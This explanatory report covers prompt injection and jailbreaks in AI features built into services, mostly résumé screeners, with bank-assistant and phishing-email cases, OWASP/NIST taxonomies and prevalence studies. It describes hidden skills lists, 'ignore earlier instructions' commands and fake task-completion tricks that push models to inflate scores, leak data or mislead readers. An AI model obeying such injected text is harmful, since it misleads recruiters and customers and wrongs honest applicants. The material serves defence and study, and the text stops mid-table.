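# Prompt injection and jailbreaks in AI features built into hiring platforms and other online services

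## How text from outsiders can steer an embedded AI feature

Prompt injection is a weakness of software built on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It occurs when the software gives a model outside text, such as a résumé to score or an email to summarise, and something in that text changes how the model does the task. A jailbreak is a related attack in which someone gets a model to produce output that its rules forbid. Both became everyday engineering problems once companies started building language models into online services.

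An embedded AI feature is a language-model function inside another service, such as the résumé ranker in recruiting software, the summary button in a mail program or the assistant on a shop's help page. The model provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains and supplies the model. The operator builds the feature and writes the model's standing instructions. The customer buys the service, and in hiring that is the employer. The user is the person at the screen, often a recruiter. Outside writers work for none of these parties, but the feature reads their text. A job applicant is an outside writer with an unusually strong motive to steer the feature. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026), which proposes a defence and test set for résumé screeners, points out that the person being evaluated supplies the evaluator's input.

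### One résumé's route to the recruiter

Suppose someone applies for an IT support job and uploads a résumé as a PDF. The file goes into an applicant tracking system, the software employers use to collect, search and process applications.

A PDF is mostly a description of how to draw a page. A recruiter sees the drawing, but the ranking software needs plain text, so an extraction tool pulls the characters out of the file, including any that no reader could make out. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined nearly 200,000 résumés from the recruiting company hireEZ for manipulation that uses this difference between the visible page and the extracted text. Résumés without any manipulation can show the same difference, for example when conversion software leaves fragments of a watermark behind.

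Many platforms then sort the text into fields such as skills, experience and education, and apply keyword or rule-based filters before any scoring. Zhang and colleagues suspect that in typical systems a stray command tends to drop out at this stage because it belongs in no field, whereas an invented skill goes into the skills field. They had no records of hiring decisions and did not test whether hidden text changed any.

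Next, the operator's software assembles the prompt, the full text the model will receive. The operator's instructions usually come first. In Barach's example, the operator instructs the model to act as a screening assistant, give a score from 0 to 100, and judge only skills, experience and credentials. The software must also include the employer's job description and the extracted résumé. In the simplest design, it joins these pieces end to end with nothing in between. The model then receives a single document containing text from the operator, the employer and the applicant, who has a strong interest in getting a high score.

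The model's output depends on how the feature is designed. Barach's screener returns a number and a verdict. Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, gave a model one job description and one résumé and asked for one of three labels: no match, potential match or strong match. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, put a job description and ten résumés in one prompt and asked for a strict ranking, so moving one applicant up moves at least one other down.

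The recruiter sees a name with a score or rank beside it. A score of 91 looks the same whether the applicant's experience or a hidden line of text produced it. Opening the PDF may not help, because the displayed page can look ordinary.

### Why the model cannot tell who is giving orders

A language model receives its instructions, the job description and the résumé as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it produces its answer by repeatedly predicting the next token. The model first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, stress that conventional models have only one embedding per token. The word "recommend" therefore enters the model as the same numbers whether it appears in an operator's request to recommend the best applicants or in a résumé that mentions clients who recommend the applicant's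 work. The model has to work out from context whether a word belongs to a command or to the material it is processing. It learns to do this only in training, and it may get it wrong.

Model providers label text with special markers that divide the sequence into roles such as system, user and tool, and they train the model to give some roles more authority than others. However, the labels are also tokens in the sequence. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models rely more on how a text sounds than on its label to identify who is speaking.

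Zverev and colleagues describe a way to test for the missing separation between instructions and data. The tester adds an unrelated instruction to a task, once in the part of the prompt meant for instructions and once in the part meant for data. A model that separates the two should follow the added instruction only when it appears in the instruction part. The test set has 9,160 pairs of instructions and inputs, and in the first study to use this method, none of the models separated instructions from data reliably. Newer models resist crude attempts. When Ye and colleagues planted plain commands in a web page that a model had to summarise, most of the models they tested followed the commands in at most 2 percent of runs. They attribute this largely to models having learned to recognise familiar attacks, which would leave the models vulnerable to unfamiliar ones.

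Barach states the condition for an injection formally. Let *P* be the assembled prompt, *I* the region of it that holds the operator's trusted instructions, and *D* the region that holds the candidate's text. An injection then needs some passage *t* such that

*t* ⊆ candidate text and *t* ⊆ *I*.

The condition means that some of the candidate's text has ended up among the instructions. If the software appends the résumé to the instructions without marking where *I* ends, the condition holds for every résumé, honest or not. The formula helps show that the operator controls where the candidate's text goes. It also assumes that the model treats *I* and *D* differently once the boundary is marked, which the experiments on real models put in doubt. Barach's measurements cannot settle whether real models do so, because they come from a simulated model that looks for commands only outside the marked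 block.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is text that the operator gave the model as material but that changes how the model does its task. In direct injection, the person using the feature types the text. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, gives the example of a translation app whose prompt asks the model to translate the following text into French, then adds whatever the user enters. If the user enters an instruction to stop translating and write like a pirate, there is a good chance the model will do that and produce no French. In indirect injection, the text is in content that the feature reads later, often on someone else's behalf. In hiring, for example, an applicant writes the text, and a recruiter who has typed nothing unusual gets the altered result.

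Injected text can steer a model without containing a command. Instruction injection tells the model what to do or conclude, while data injection adds hidden content without a command, such as a list of skills, to raise a match or a score. Data injection was by far the more common kind in the résumés that Zhang and colleagues studied. Even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would not stop it, because the model would still read the hidden skills as data and count them as qualifications. Visible praise can also raise a résumé's ranking. Baxi and colleagues added one sentence of praise, with no command and no new qualification, to one of ten equally qualified résumés. That résumé rose by about four places on average with DeepSeek-V3.2, an open Chinese model, but by less than one with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, so models vary a great deal in how much they count praise as evidence.

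A jailbreak has a different aim. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in the American research organisation's reference material on attack techniques, defines it as getting a model past its safety behaviour or guardrails to elicit outputs that the model "is intended to withhold". In a harmless example, the operator of a homework service has forbidden the model to write whole essays. A pupil asks for a story in which a character writes the essay, and the model includes the full essay in the story. Because the output itself breaks the rule, anyone who knew the rule could tell from the answer that something had gone wrong, and a filter that checks answers before the pupil sees them could detect it too.

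An applicant can hide a line in a résumé that leads the model to rate them a strong match. Mu and colleagues distinguish this attack, which corrupts a decision the application is supposed to make, from jailbreaking, which makes a model generate restricted content. A filter on outputs won't catch this rating, because "strong match" is an answer the operator wants the model to be able to give and would be correct for another applicant. The model provider's safety training doesn't help much either if its purpose is to stop the model from producing hate speech or instructions for crimes.

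Detecting the damage requires comparing the results for the original and altered résumés. Mu and colleagues number their three labels 0, 1 and 2 and count an attack as successful when the altered résumé gets a higher number than the original did for the same job. An operator usually can't make this comparison because it has only the résumé that was submitted.

People use the two terms inconsistently, which makes vendors' test results hard to interpret. Willison (2024) objected to this in a post titled *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. In the wording preserved in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, prompt injection requires a developer's trusted prompt joined to untrusted input, while jailbreaking is an attack on safety filters built into the model. By that standard, the pupil's trick is a direct injection, because the rule against essays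 is in the operator's prompt and not in the model. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, defines prompt injection more broadly. According to the trade publication SC Media, OWASP's definition covers any prompt that alters a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways, including one that simply asks a chatbot to ignore its guardrails.

Here "jailbreak" covers breaking the operator's rules as well as the provider's, because an operator has to enforce both. The term's overlap with "prompt injection" is harmless if readers check what a given test measured. A product that blocks 95 percent of "prompt injections" may have been tested only on users asking for forbidden content, in which case the figure is little evidence of how well it resists instructions hidden in résumés.

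### From keyword stuffing to indirect injection

Hiding text from people while showing it to machines is much older than language models. Website owners used to pad their pages with search terms, sometimes invisibly, to rank higher in search results. Mu and colleagues liken hidden keywords in résumés to that practice. The older of the two collections Zhang and colleagues examined begins in July 2019, and concealed skills, work experience and job-related text already appear in its early years. Those applicants were presumably targeting conventional résumé parsers and keyword search. Their method still works on language models, which is one reason data injection required no new technique.

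Commands came later, with models that follow instructions in plain language. In September 2022 Riley Goodside published examples in which OpenAI's GPT-3 abandoned a translation because the sentence to be translated contained an instruction to do so. A day later Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection". Willison has never claimed to have discovered the attack, and later credited a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, with using the term on 13 May 2022, also by analogy with attacks on databases.

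One of the first public victims of prompt injection was a recruitment startup. On 15 September 2022, according to Willison, it released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any post mentioning remote work. People quickly found that they could dictate the bot's replies, and one person got it to repeat its instructions, which were to respond with a positive attitude towards remote work. The bot didn't rank job candidates, so the harm was mostly embarrassment.

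In all of these cases the attacker was talking to the model. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" and showed that someone with no access to an application could still steer it by placing text where the application would later retrieve it. One of their targets was the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, which could read the page the user had open. Instructions on the page affected the model even when the user could not see them. The researchers also predicted attacks through emails written for an assistant that processes the inbox. A résumé can carry the same kind of attack into a hiring platform, and the attacker does not have to hope the system will find the text, because the employer has asked for it.

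Prompt injection remains a problem even as models improve. OWASP's 2026 list of risks for language-model applications, dated 3 August, still ranks it first, according to the software vendor Respan.

### Where the comparison with SQL injection fails

The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an attack on databases. Programs use the SQL language to send commands to a database. A poorly written website may build a command by pasting in whatever a visitor enters, such as a username. A visitor who enters a fragment of SQL instead of a name can end the intended command early and add another, such as one that deletes the table of users. Both this attack and the one on the résumé prompt work because the program joins trusted and untrusted text into one string, which another system then interprets.

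Parameterised queries reliably prevent SQL injection in databases. The program sends the command with a placeholder for the username and supplies the username separately. The database treats whatever fills the placeholder as a value, even if it is valid SQL, so the defence doesn't depend on recognising the attack.

In the first post, Willison hoped for an equivalent of parameterised SQL queries, with one model input for instructions and another for data. A reader, Niel Thiart, pointed out that one of OpenAI's models already had two such inputs, and text in the data input could still override the instructions because the model did not keep the two separate. Four days after the first post, Willison (2022) admitted in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* to knowing how to beat SQL injection but having no reliable way to beat prompt injection. By April 2023, Willison had added a note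 to the first post saying that the parameterised solution looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture of language models.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, its technical director for platforms research, uses a recruiter's CV scorer as the example. A database engine executes commands, and it stores data or uses it in queries, so a fix can enforce the difference. A language model has no such distinction, because inside it "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can train a model to favour instructions, or mark the data for it, but these methods add the distinction to a technology that lacks it. David C therefore thinks it very possible that no one will ever fully eliminate prompt injection the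 way parameterised queries can eliminate SQL injection. This is a judgement about today's models, not a proof, and ASIDE, for example, is an attempt to build the distinction into the embeddings.

David C prefers a comparison with the "confused deputy", a program that has some privilege and can be tricked into using it for a person who lacks it. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is, in David C's phrase, an "inherently confusable deputy", so the sensible course is to limit the damage the confusion can do. For an assistant that can send emails or move money, that means taking powers away. This is harder with a résumé scorer, because the only power it needs is to influence who gets an interview, and the applicant wants to influence that same decision.

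How much an imperfect defence matters also differs between the two settings. Willison argues that stopping 99 percent of attacks is a failing grade in security, because attackers keep trying until something gets through. His argument is convincing where attackers can try repeatedly and see the results. Zhang and colleagues assume a weaker opponent, an applicant who knows that screening software is common but cannot query the employer's system or see its instructions. This applicant sends one résumé and may never learn the score. But a large platform receives résumés from many such applicants, and a trick that works can spread as career advice.

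SQL injection first appeared in the 1990s and, by David C's account, peaked around 2010, when much of the web already relied on databases and few sites had protected themselves. Better defaults made it rare only after a decade of breaches. David C fears a similar wave as companies add language models to most of their applications, with no equivalent of the parameterised query to end it. The advice to operators is that a language model may not suit a system whose security cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

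## Listing every place where outside text reaches the model

An operator who uses a language model first has to find out which parts of its input outsiders can write. This is difficult because the software assembles each prompt from pieces that different teams added at different times, and perhaps nobody has ever read a complete one. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide from a company that trains security testers, recommends listing everything that enters the model's context: the operator's instructions, the user's input, retrieved documents, replies from other software, stored memory and the earlier conversation. An injection can enter through any item that an outsider can write to.

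For each field, file or retrieved page, the operator should record:

- who can write it, directly or through someone else
- who normally looks at it
- whether that person sees the same text as the model
- what the model's output decides

Text is untrusted if anyone outside the operator's control could have written it. A human reviewer may catch a manipulation, but only if the screen shows the same text the model read. Outsiders will try harder to manipulate decisions that matter more to them, so the inputs to those decisions deserve more care.

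### An inventory for a hiring platform

The table below lists every place where outside text reaches the model on an imaginary platform that ranks applicants, answers their questions in a chat, asks them screening questions and writes summaries for hiring managers.

| Input | Who can write it | Who looks at it | Same text as the model? | What the output decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé | The applicant, and any agency or job board that forwards it | The recruiter, often only after the ranking | Not always, because extraction can pick up text the page does not show | The score or rank, and so who gets a closer look |
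| Cover letter | The applicant, or someone helping them | The recruiter, if anyone | Usually, if typed into a form; as uncertain as the résumé if uploaded | Part of the score, or a line in the summary |
| Profile | The applicant, at any time, often on another site | The recruiter, and the public if the site is open | Roughly, though an import may include fields the recruiter's screen leaves out | Whether a search finds the candidate, and the score |
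| Linked website | The applicant and anyone else who can edit or post on the site, even after the application | The recruiter, if they follow the link | Often not, because a page's code can contain text the browser does not display | Whether the summary treats claimed work as real |
| File metadata, such as title, author and keywords | Whoever made or converted the file, and their software | Almost nobody | No | Nothing, ideally; the score, if the software passes it on |
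| Chat with the candidate | The applicant, live | The applicant, and a recruiter who may read only a summary | Yes for the transcript, no for the summary | The chatbot's replies, the screening result, perhaps an interview slot |
| Recruiter's notes | The recruiter, and the author of anything the recruiter pastes in | The recruiter and colleagues | Usually | The summary a hiring manager reads |

Even the text in the résumé row may have more than one author. Zhang and colleagues describe applicant tracking systems that take in résumés from job boards, career sites, employee referrals and connections to other companies' software. The sources were so varied that the researchers could not work out how many résumés had entered the pool in a given period. Any intermediary may convert the file or add text, so an operator who finds something odd in a résumé cannot assume that the applicant put it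 there.

File metadata is the easiest entry to forget because hardly anyone opens it. Mu and colleagues put test injections in metadata, at the beginning and end of a profile's "About" section, and at the end of the résumé. They combined these four places with four kinds of content to produce sixteen attack configurations. For most jobs, metadata contains nothing useful about the candidate, so an operator loses little by leaving it out of the prompt.

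The recruiter's notes can contain outside text, even though an employee of the customer writes them. Recruiters paste in paragraphs from candidates' emails, references from former managers, and messages from agencies. The software labels this text as the recruiter's, although someone else wrote it with their own motives. Similarly, if the platform saves a model's summary of an applicant's résumé and another feature reads it a month later, the inventory should still list the applicant as a possible source.

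Recruiters' notes also need protection from being read by candidates. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) warns in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that users can sometimes extract material the model was only meant to summarise, such as database rows or the text of a PDF, by asking for it. If the candidate's chat and the recruiter's notes share a prompt, the candidate may be able to read the notes. So the operator should record which inputs the model reads together and who receives the answer.

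The table leaves out the job description because the employer writes it and has little reason to sabotage its own ranking. But if the platform adds an assistant that recommends jobs to applicants, a fraudulent employer could use the job description to steer that assistant. A field can therefore need a separate row for each feature that uses it.

### Overlooked inputs at a bank and in an inbox

bunq, an online bank with more than 20 million customers, has an AI assistant in its app that answers questions about a customer's account. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe how a transfer of two cents could turn the assistant against the customer. The sender put text in the transfer's description field. When the customer later asked for an overview of recent transactions, the assistant fetched the records and passed them to the model,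 including the description. The model's reply then carried a phishing message that looked like a request from the bank to confirm the customer's identity again.

Blue41, a security company working with bunq, ran this as a controlled demonstration, and its case study is also advertising. The evidence is still useful because Blue41 tested the bank's real assistant and says that both companies later confirmed that the fixes worked.

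Anyone who could send the customer money could write in that field. The customer might see the description in the transaction list but would have no reason to expect it to affect what the assistant wrote. The attack could do harm even if the assistant couldn't move money, because the customer would trust a message that appeared inside the bank's own app and could mention real transactions. Vissers and Van hamme list other text that can reach an assistant the same way, including payment references, merchant details, support messages, uploaded documents and staff notes about customers.

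bunq already had guardrails, meaning filters meant to catch attacks. According to Vissers and Van hamme, the description got past them because it resembled ordinary transaction data when read alone. It became dangerous only after the assistant placed it among the rest of the model's input. They recommend leaving a field out of the prompt unless the customer's question requires it. That reduces the exposure, though some ordinary questions, such as what a particular payment was for, do require the description.

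Email is a more obvious source of outside text. Until recently, phishing emails targeted only people, but they can now also target the AI assistants that summarise inboxes. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports on one such campaign, which the security company Barracuda described on 7 October 2026. Each message contained a password-protected attachment for the recipient, with the password in the email, and concealed text for the recipient's AI assistant. The concealed text could make the assistant's summary present the message as legitimate or urgent, and so bring back a recipient who had ignored it.

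The sample that Barracuda examined looked like routine internal mail. It came from a public-sector domain and carried a trusted spam score, which helped it pass filters that rely on a sender's reputation. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino's report gives no count of assistants that passed on the false urgency, so the finding shows that criminals are trying this but not how often it works. An attempt is enough reason to include the inbox in an inventory. A hiring platform that reads recruiters' mail to update candidate records has the same input, and recruiters regularly receive mail from strangers.

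### Sorting injections by route, content and aim

An injection's route is how the text reaches the model. An applicant can type it directly into the candidate chat or submit it in a document, such as a résumé that the platform ranks on arrival. The service can also store the text and read it later, as bunq's assistant did with the payment description. The same text can take more than one route, for example when a platform saves a chat and summarises it for a recruiter a week later.

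How text reaches the model affects where an operator can check it. The software can inspect a new résumé before the model sees it. Stored text may have entered the database years before the AI feature existed, when nobody had a reason to check it, so the operator has to inspect it when the feature reads it. One input can also lead the model to another. NIST describes multi-stage injections, in which the first passage only directs the model to another resource that contains the rest. On a hiring platform that can follow links, a harmless-looking résumé could send the model to a website that contains the malicious instructions.

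An injection contains either a command or hidden material without one. Zhang and colleagues group injected commands by how the writer tries to make the model accept them. The simplest method is to add the command to the surrounding text. Writers may also tell the model to ignore its earlier instructions, use special characters to disrupt the prompt's structure, or pretend that the original task is complete so that the command looks like the next task. Some writers combine these methods.

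Researchers have also built programs that search for wording that pushes a particular model towards a chosen answer. The wording they find often looks like nonsense to people. Many of these programs need access to the model's internals or permission to query it repeatedly, which an ordinary applicant does not have. However, some published methods need no contact with the target model.

Zhang and colleagues found that data injections made up over 90 percent of the manipulated résumés they detected. They sort these injections by their hidden content, such as skills, work experience or job requirements. Mu and colleagues use similar categories in their tests, including invented experience and invisible keywords. They chose the keywords for each job automatically by matching its description against a vocabulary of professional skills from LinkedIn job data.

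Data injection differs from ordinary exaggeration because the claim is hidden from the recruiter. If an applicant openly claims five years of experience they do not have, the recruiter can see the claim, and an interview or reference check may expose it. A hidden claim can raise the applicant's score without the recruiter having a chance to question it. An operator who defends only against injected commands does not address most of the known résumé manipulation.

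An injection's aim is what its writer wants to happen. Barracuda's other examples, as Mascellino reports them, cover the main aims. One is to change a verdict, as when a résumé contains hidden text asking for top marks. Another is to extract data, as when a message gets a support chatbot to reveal its configuration. A third is to trigger an action, as when altered web documentation causes a coding assistant to insert a line that leaks passwords. The fourth is to mislead the reader, as when hidden text in an invoice email makes the summary include a false request to change a supplier's payment details. The reader may then send money to the attacker.

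Who might notice an injection depends on its aim. A leaked configuration or a strange line of code leaves evidence someone can find, but an inflated résumé score doesn't, and the other applicants it harms never see the score. A misleading summary falls in between, because the reader could open the original message but uses the summary to avoid reading it.

### How OWASP and NIST name these attacks

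Auditors, customers and vendors often refer to two public lists, and their terms do not quite match. One is the current Top 10 for LLM Applications from OWASP (2026). SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced in partnership with OWASP, gives the order:

1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency
4. Supply chain risks
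5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses
10. Improper output handling

OWASP has broadened its first entry, prompt injection. In 2023, according to SC Media, OWASP described it narrowly, as something close to jailbreaking. By 2025 the entry distinguished direct from indirect injection and included systems that retrieve documents or combine text with images. The security company Invicti (2026) notes that the new edition also covers attacks across different media and text that persists in a model's memory. The input need not come from the user, be visible or readable to a person, or be malicious. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the definition also covers a legitimate user's input that has an unintended effect. A candidate who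 has written prompts for a living could cause this accidentally by quoting some in a portfolio.

Prompt injection's place at the top of the OWASP list is weaker evidence than it may appear. According to HackerDNA, OWASP based 75 percent of the ranking on a vote among practitioners and 25 percent on recorded incidents. Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that companies work hard to stop it, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That may be right, but in hiring, attacks may also go unreported because employers never learn that a score was false. Neither explanation establishes how common the attacks are, so the ranking is not a sound basis for an operator to estimate its own risk.

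The current edition of NIST's taxonomy, from March 2025, classifies attacks by what the attacker controls and wants. In a "direct prompting attack", the attacker is the system's main user. NIST uses "direct prompt injection" only when that user's instructions are combined with more trusted ones, such as the operator's. It defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack meant to get around restrictions on output, but it also lists jailbreaking among the techniques an indirect attacker can use.

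In NIST's scheme, indirect prompt injection requires "resource control", the ability to change a document, web page or other resource that the model will read while running. The attacker is a third party, and the victim is often the main user. By these definitions, an applicant who attacks the system does so directly through the candidate chat and indirectly through the résumé, so the operator may need different tests for each route, even when the same person uses both.

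NIST also sorts attacks by the attacker's goal. The table below matches those goals to the aims above. The OWASP column is approximate because OWASP lists weaknesses rather than motives, and prompt injection can lead to any of the other weaknesses on its list.

| Aim | Hiring example | NIST's goal | Closest OWASP entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a verdict | A hidden line raises an applicant's score | Integrity violation | Prompt injection |
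| Extract data | The candidate chat reveals a recruiter's notes | Privacy compromise | Sensitive information disclosure |
| Trigger an action | The assistant books an interview that nobody approved | Integrity violation | Excessive agency |
| Mislead the reader | A summary leaves out a missing licence | Integrity violation | Misinformation |

Hidden context exposure is the OWASP entry closest to a candidate extracting the operator's own instructions. For that risk, according to SC Media, OWASP advises assuming that users can discover such text and keeping passwords and other secrets out of it.

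NIST lists two further attacker goals. "Misuse enablement" covers jailbreaks that produce forbidden output. "Availability breakdown" means making the system slow or unusable for others, for instance by giving the model a long, pointless task. An applicant would usually gain nothing from that, but if a platform ranks ten résumés in one prompt, one bad file could spoil the result for all ten. OWASP's closest entry, unbounded consumption, includes the cost of such wasted work.

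Hidden skills lists don't fit NIST's terms well, because NIST describes indirect injection mainly as a way to pass instructions to the model through data. OWASP's broader wording covers them more easily. A vendor could therefore report good results against "indirect prompt injection" after testing only instructions. A buyer can check by asking which routes, kinds of content and attacker goals the test covered.

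### How an inventory goes wrong

A platform might launch a ranker that reads the résumé and the job description, after listing and testing both inputs. Six months later, another team adds a box for a portfolio link. The ranker's software collects every field in the candidate's record, so it starts sending the linked page to the model even though nobody changed the ranker. The inventory now omits the linked page, and the recorded test results don't cover it.

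An existing field can also start carrying outside text to the model when an assistant begins reading it. Bank records included transaction descriptions long before any assistant read them, so a team that reviewed only newly added fields would have missed the description field at bunq.

An operator is less likely to miss a source if it builds the inventory from saved copies of the full prompt, which show what the model received and not only what applicants submitted through the upload form. Someone can then trace each passage back to its author. The software can also admit only approved fields, so that a new field stays out until a person has added it to the inventory. Approved fields can still contain malicious text, and saved prompts contain personal data that the operator must protect.

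The text extracted from a résumé may include words that a recruiter can't see on the page. One extraction tool may return only the main text, while another adds comments, form entries or metadata. Replacing the tool can therefore add new material to the prompt and make the inventory wrong, even when no field has changed. The inventory should list the extracted text as the model's input, with the tool's name and version, and the operator should compare the two tools' output on the same files before switching.

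The text that reaches the model also depends on what kind of input the model accepts. A ranker that receives only extracted characters cannot read words inside a photograph or a scanned certificate. If the operator later switches to a model that accepts images of the pages, those words become part of its input, even if the file and the upload form stay the same.

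## Estimating how common résumé manipulation is and whether it works

An operator deciding how much effort to spend protecting the inputs that applicants can write needs to know how many résumés contain manipulation and how much it changes their scores. Published estimates of how common manipulation is range from 0.01 percent to 41 percent, mainly because they count different things. In laboratory tests, manipulation has large effects on some models, but nobody has published evidence from real hiring decisions.

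### What the hireEZ résumés contained

The best measurement comes from Zhang and colleagues, who analyzed 196,682 résumés from two parts of hireEZ's business. One set came from a product that matches applicants to jobs, covering July 2024 to November 2025, and the other from several companies' applicant tracking systems, covering July 2019 to December 2025. The detector searched for text hidden from human readers, then used a language model to judge whether that text was an attempt to manipulate screening. It flagged 2,030 résumés, about 1 percent.

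| | Matching product | Applicant tracking systems |
|---|---|---|
| Résumés examined | 83,277 | 113,405 |
| Flagged as manipulated | 993 (1.19%) | 1,037 (0.91%) |
| Data injections, as a share of those flagged | 90.5% | 95.7% |
| Instruction injections, as a share of those flagged | 9.5% | 4.3% |
| Frequency of instruction injections | about 1 résumé in 880 | about 1 résumé in 2,500 |

The last row is calculated from the others. Instruction injections make up 9.5 percent of 993 résumés (about 94) and 4.3 percent of 1,037 (about 45), so roughly 140 of nearly 200,000 résumés contained a hidden command. But *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), Duke University's press release on the study, gives the share with "hidden instructions" as 1 percent or more. That is about ten times too high for the matching product and more than twenty times too high for the tracking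 systems.

About 60 percent of the commands combined several techniques, and 28 percent were simple demands. None used the machine-optimised wording that researchers have developed, so the applicants seem to have copied advice or improvised.

The 1 percent figure is uncertain because the detector flagged some honest résumés and missed some manipulated ones. Zhang and colleagues checked samples of the flagged résumés by hand and estimated that about 86 percent were manipulated, which would reduce the total from 2,030 to about 1,750. They also ran a second, slower detector on 62,029 résumés, which found 41 confirmed manipulations that the first had missed. The two kinds of error nearly cancel out in that subset, where the first detector flagged 1.28 percent of résumés and the rate corrected for both errors is about 1.17 percent.

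Zhang and colleagues call their 1 percent figure a conservative lower bound, but it isn't strictly one because it includes false alarms. The true rate could still be much higher. They hand-checked 100 of the résumés that both detectors had cleared and found nothing hidden, but at the usual 95 percent confidence level, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 3 percent. The detectors could therefore have missed more manipulated résumés than they caught.

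Some of these applicants may not have known about the hidden text. Tianlong Chen, one of the study's authors, told Kingery that some may have used templates that already contained it. The study also gives an operator little reason to single out particular groups. In the matching product, the rate was 1.26 percent for people with master's degrees and 1.07 percent for those with bachelor's degrees. Technology workers submitted the largest number of manipulated résumés, but only because so many of them applied, and their rate was close to the average.

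### Whether manipulation is increasing

The study's figures show a rise in manipulated résumés followed by a fall, although according to its abstract their prevalence has "increased noticeably" in the past one to two years. In the tracking-system résumés, the rate stayed between 0.6 and 0.8 percent from late 2019 to late 2023, jumped to about 1.2 percent in 2024, and fell to 0.67 percent by the second half of 2025. The rate in the matching product also fell, from about 1.5 percent in mid-2024 to about 1.0 percent in late 2025.

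The number of manipulated résumés did keep growing. Zhang and colleagues estimated it for the matching product by multiplying each month's rate by the total number of résumés received. Kingery reports that it rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. If the rate fell by a third over the same months, the total number of résumés must have grown about tenfold. The sevenfold rise therefore mostly reflects growth in the number of résumés hireEZ handled, and is weak evidence about whether applicants were becoming more willing to cheat. hireEZ's staff may have seven times as many flagged files to deal with, but another platform can't use the figure as a forecast.

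Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise in 2024, and that the rate later fell because applicants became more cautious as employers learned of the practice. Their data don't test either explanation. The measured rate would also fall if applicants switched to concealment methods that the detector misses.

Short-term changes in the rate can also be misleading. The matching-product sample contains about 5,000 résumés a month, so a rate of 1.2 percent means about 60 flagged résumés. Chance alone could easily move the monthly rate anywhere between 0.9 and 1.5 percent. An operator with fewer résumés will see even larger random swings.

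Commands may be growing more common relative to hidden skills. They made up a larger share of the manipulation in the matching product, which has the more recent résumés. But the two sets of résumés also come from different sources, so the difference may have nothing to do with time.

### Why the estimates disagree

The job site Indeed counted only injected instructions. Augey, Levy and Akdemir (2026) estimate in *RAPIDS* that at least 0.01 percent of the résumés on its live service contain them. The hireEZ figures for commands are four to eleven times higher. Indeed's estimate is a minimum because it leaves out any résumés missed by the language model that picked out suspicious ones. At that rate, a platform that receives a million résumés a day would get at least a hundred with injected instructions. The team's test set has 168 manipulated résumés out of 1,945, nearly 9 percent, but that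 proportion does not show how common manipulation is because the researchers deliberately included extra manipulated résumés.

ManpowerGroup, a large staffing company, has given a much higher figure. It detects hidden text in about 100,000 résumés a year, roughly 10 percent of those it scans with AI, according to *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. Dodds (2025) reported in *Can AI 'prompt-injections' actually help you land a job interview?* that the 10 percent applied only to résumés scanned by a new system called Sophie, and that Max Leaming, who leads the company's data science, thought the share of all résumés was probably a "single digit percentage".

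The hiring platform Greenhouse estimated that 1 percent of the résumés it reviewed in the first half of 2025 contained some kind of trick, such as a hidden prompt. *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won't Fool Hiring Algorithms* (Rumage, 2025) describes both companies' figures as shares of résumés with hidden text, which makes them look like conflicting measurements of the same thing.

Not all hidden text is manipulation. In the hireEZ study, about 2 percent of résumés contained text that the software's visual checks marked as suspicious, and the detector flagged about half of those résumés as manipulated. Counting all suspicious hidden text would therefore have roughly doubled hireEZ's rate, but left it far below 10 percent. The rest of the gap must come from differences in the résumés or in how the systems search them. Leaming told Dodds that recruiters and résumé-sending services may add hidden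 text themselves, so a company's rate could depend on how résumés reach it.

The highest figure comes from Greenhouse's survey *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025), in which 41 percent of 1,200 American job seekers admitted to using hidden text to get past AI filters, and 52 percent of the others were considering it. Paoli's *Trust is at an all-time low for both job seekers and recruiters* (2025) adds that the share who admitted to it was 65 percent in IT and 54 percent in banking or finance.

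This survey is hard to reconcile with Greenhouse's own estimate that 1 percent of résumés contain a trick. The survey counts people who have used hidden text at least once, while the detection figure counts résumés. But if 41 percent of applicants use it and everyone applies equally often, either those applicants hide text in only about one application in forty or the software misses nearly all of it. More likely, many respondents misunderstood the question. Someone who had prompted ChatGPT to improve a résumé might well say yes when asked about "prompt injections".

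In the same survey, 22 percent of American hiring managers said they had caught applicants hiding prompts in résumés. That is compatible with a low rate of manipulation among résumés. If 1 percent of résumés are manipulated, a manager who receives 100 has a 63 percent chance of receiving at least one manipulated résumé.

| Source of the figure | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
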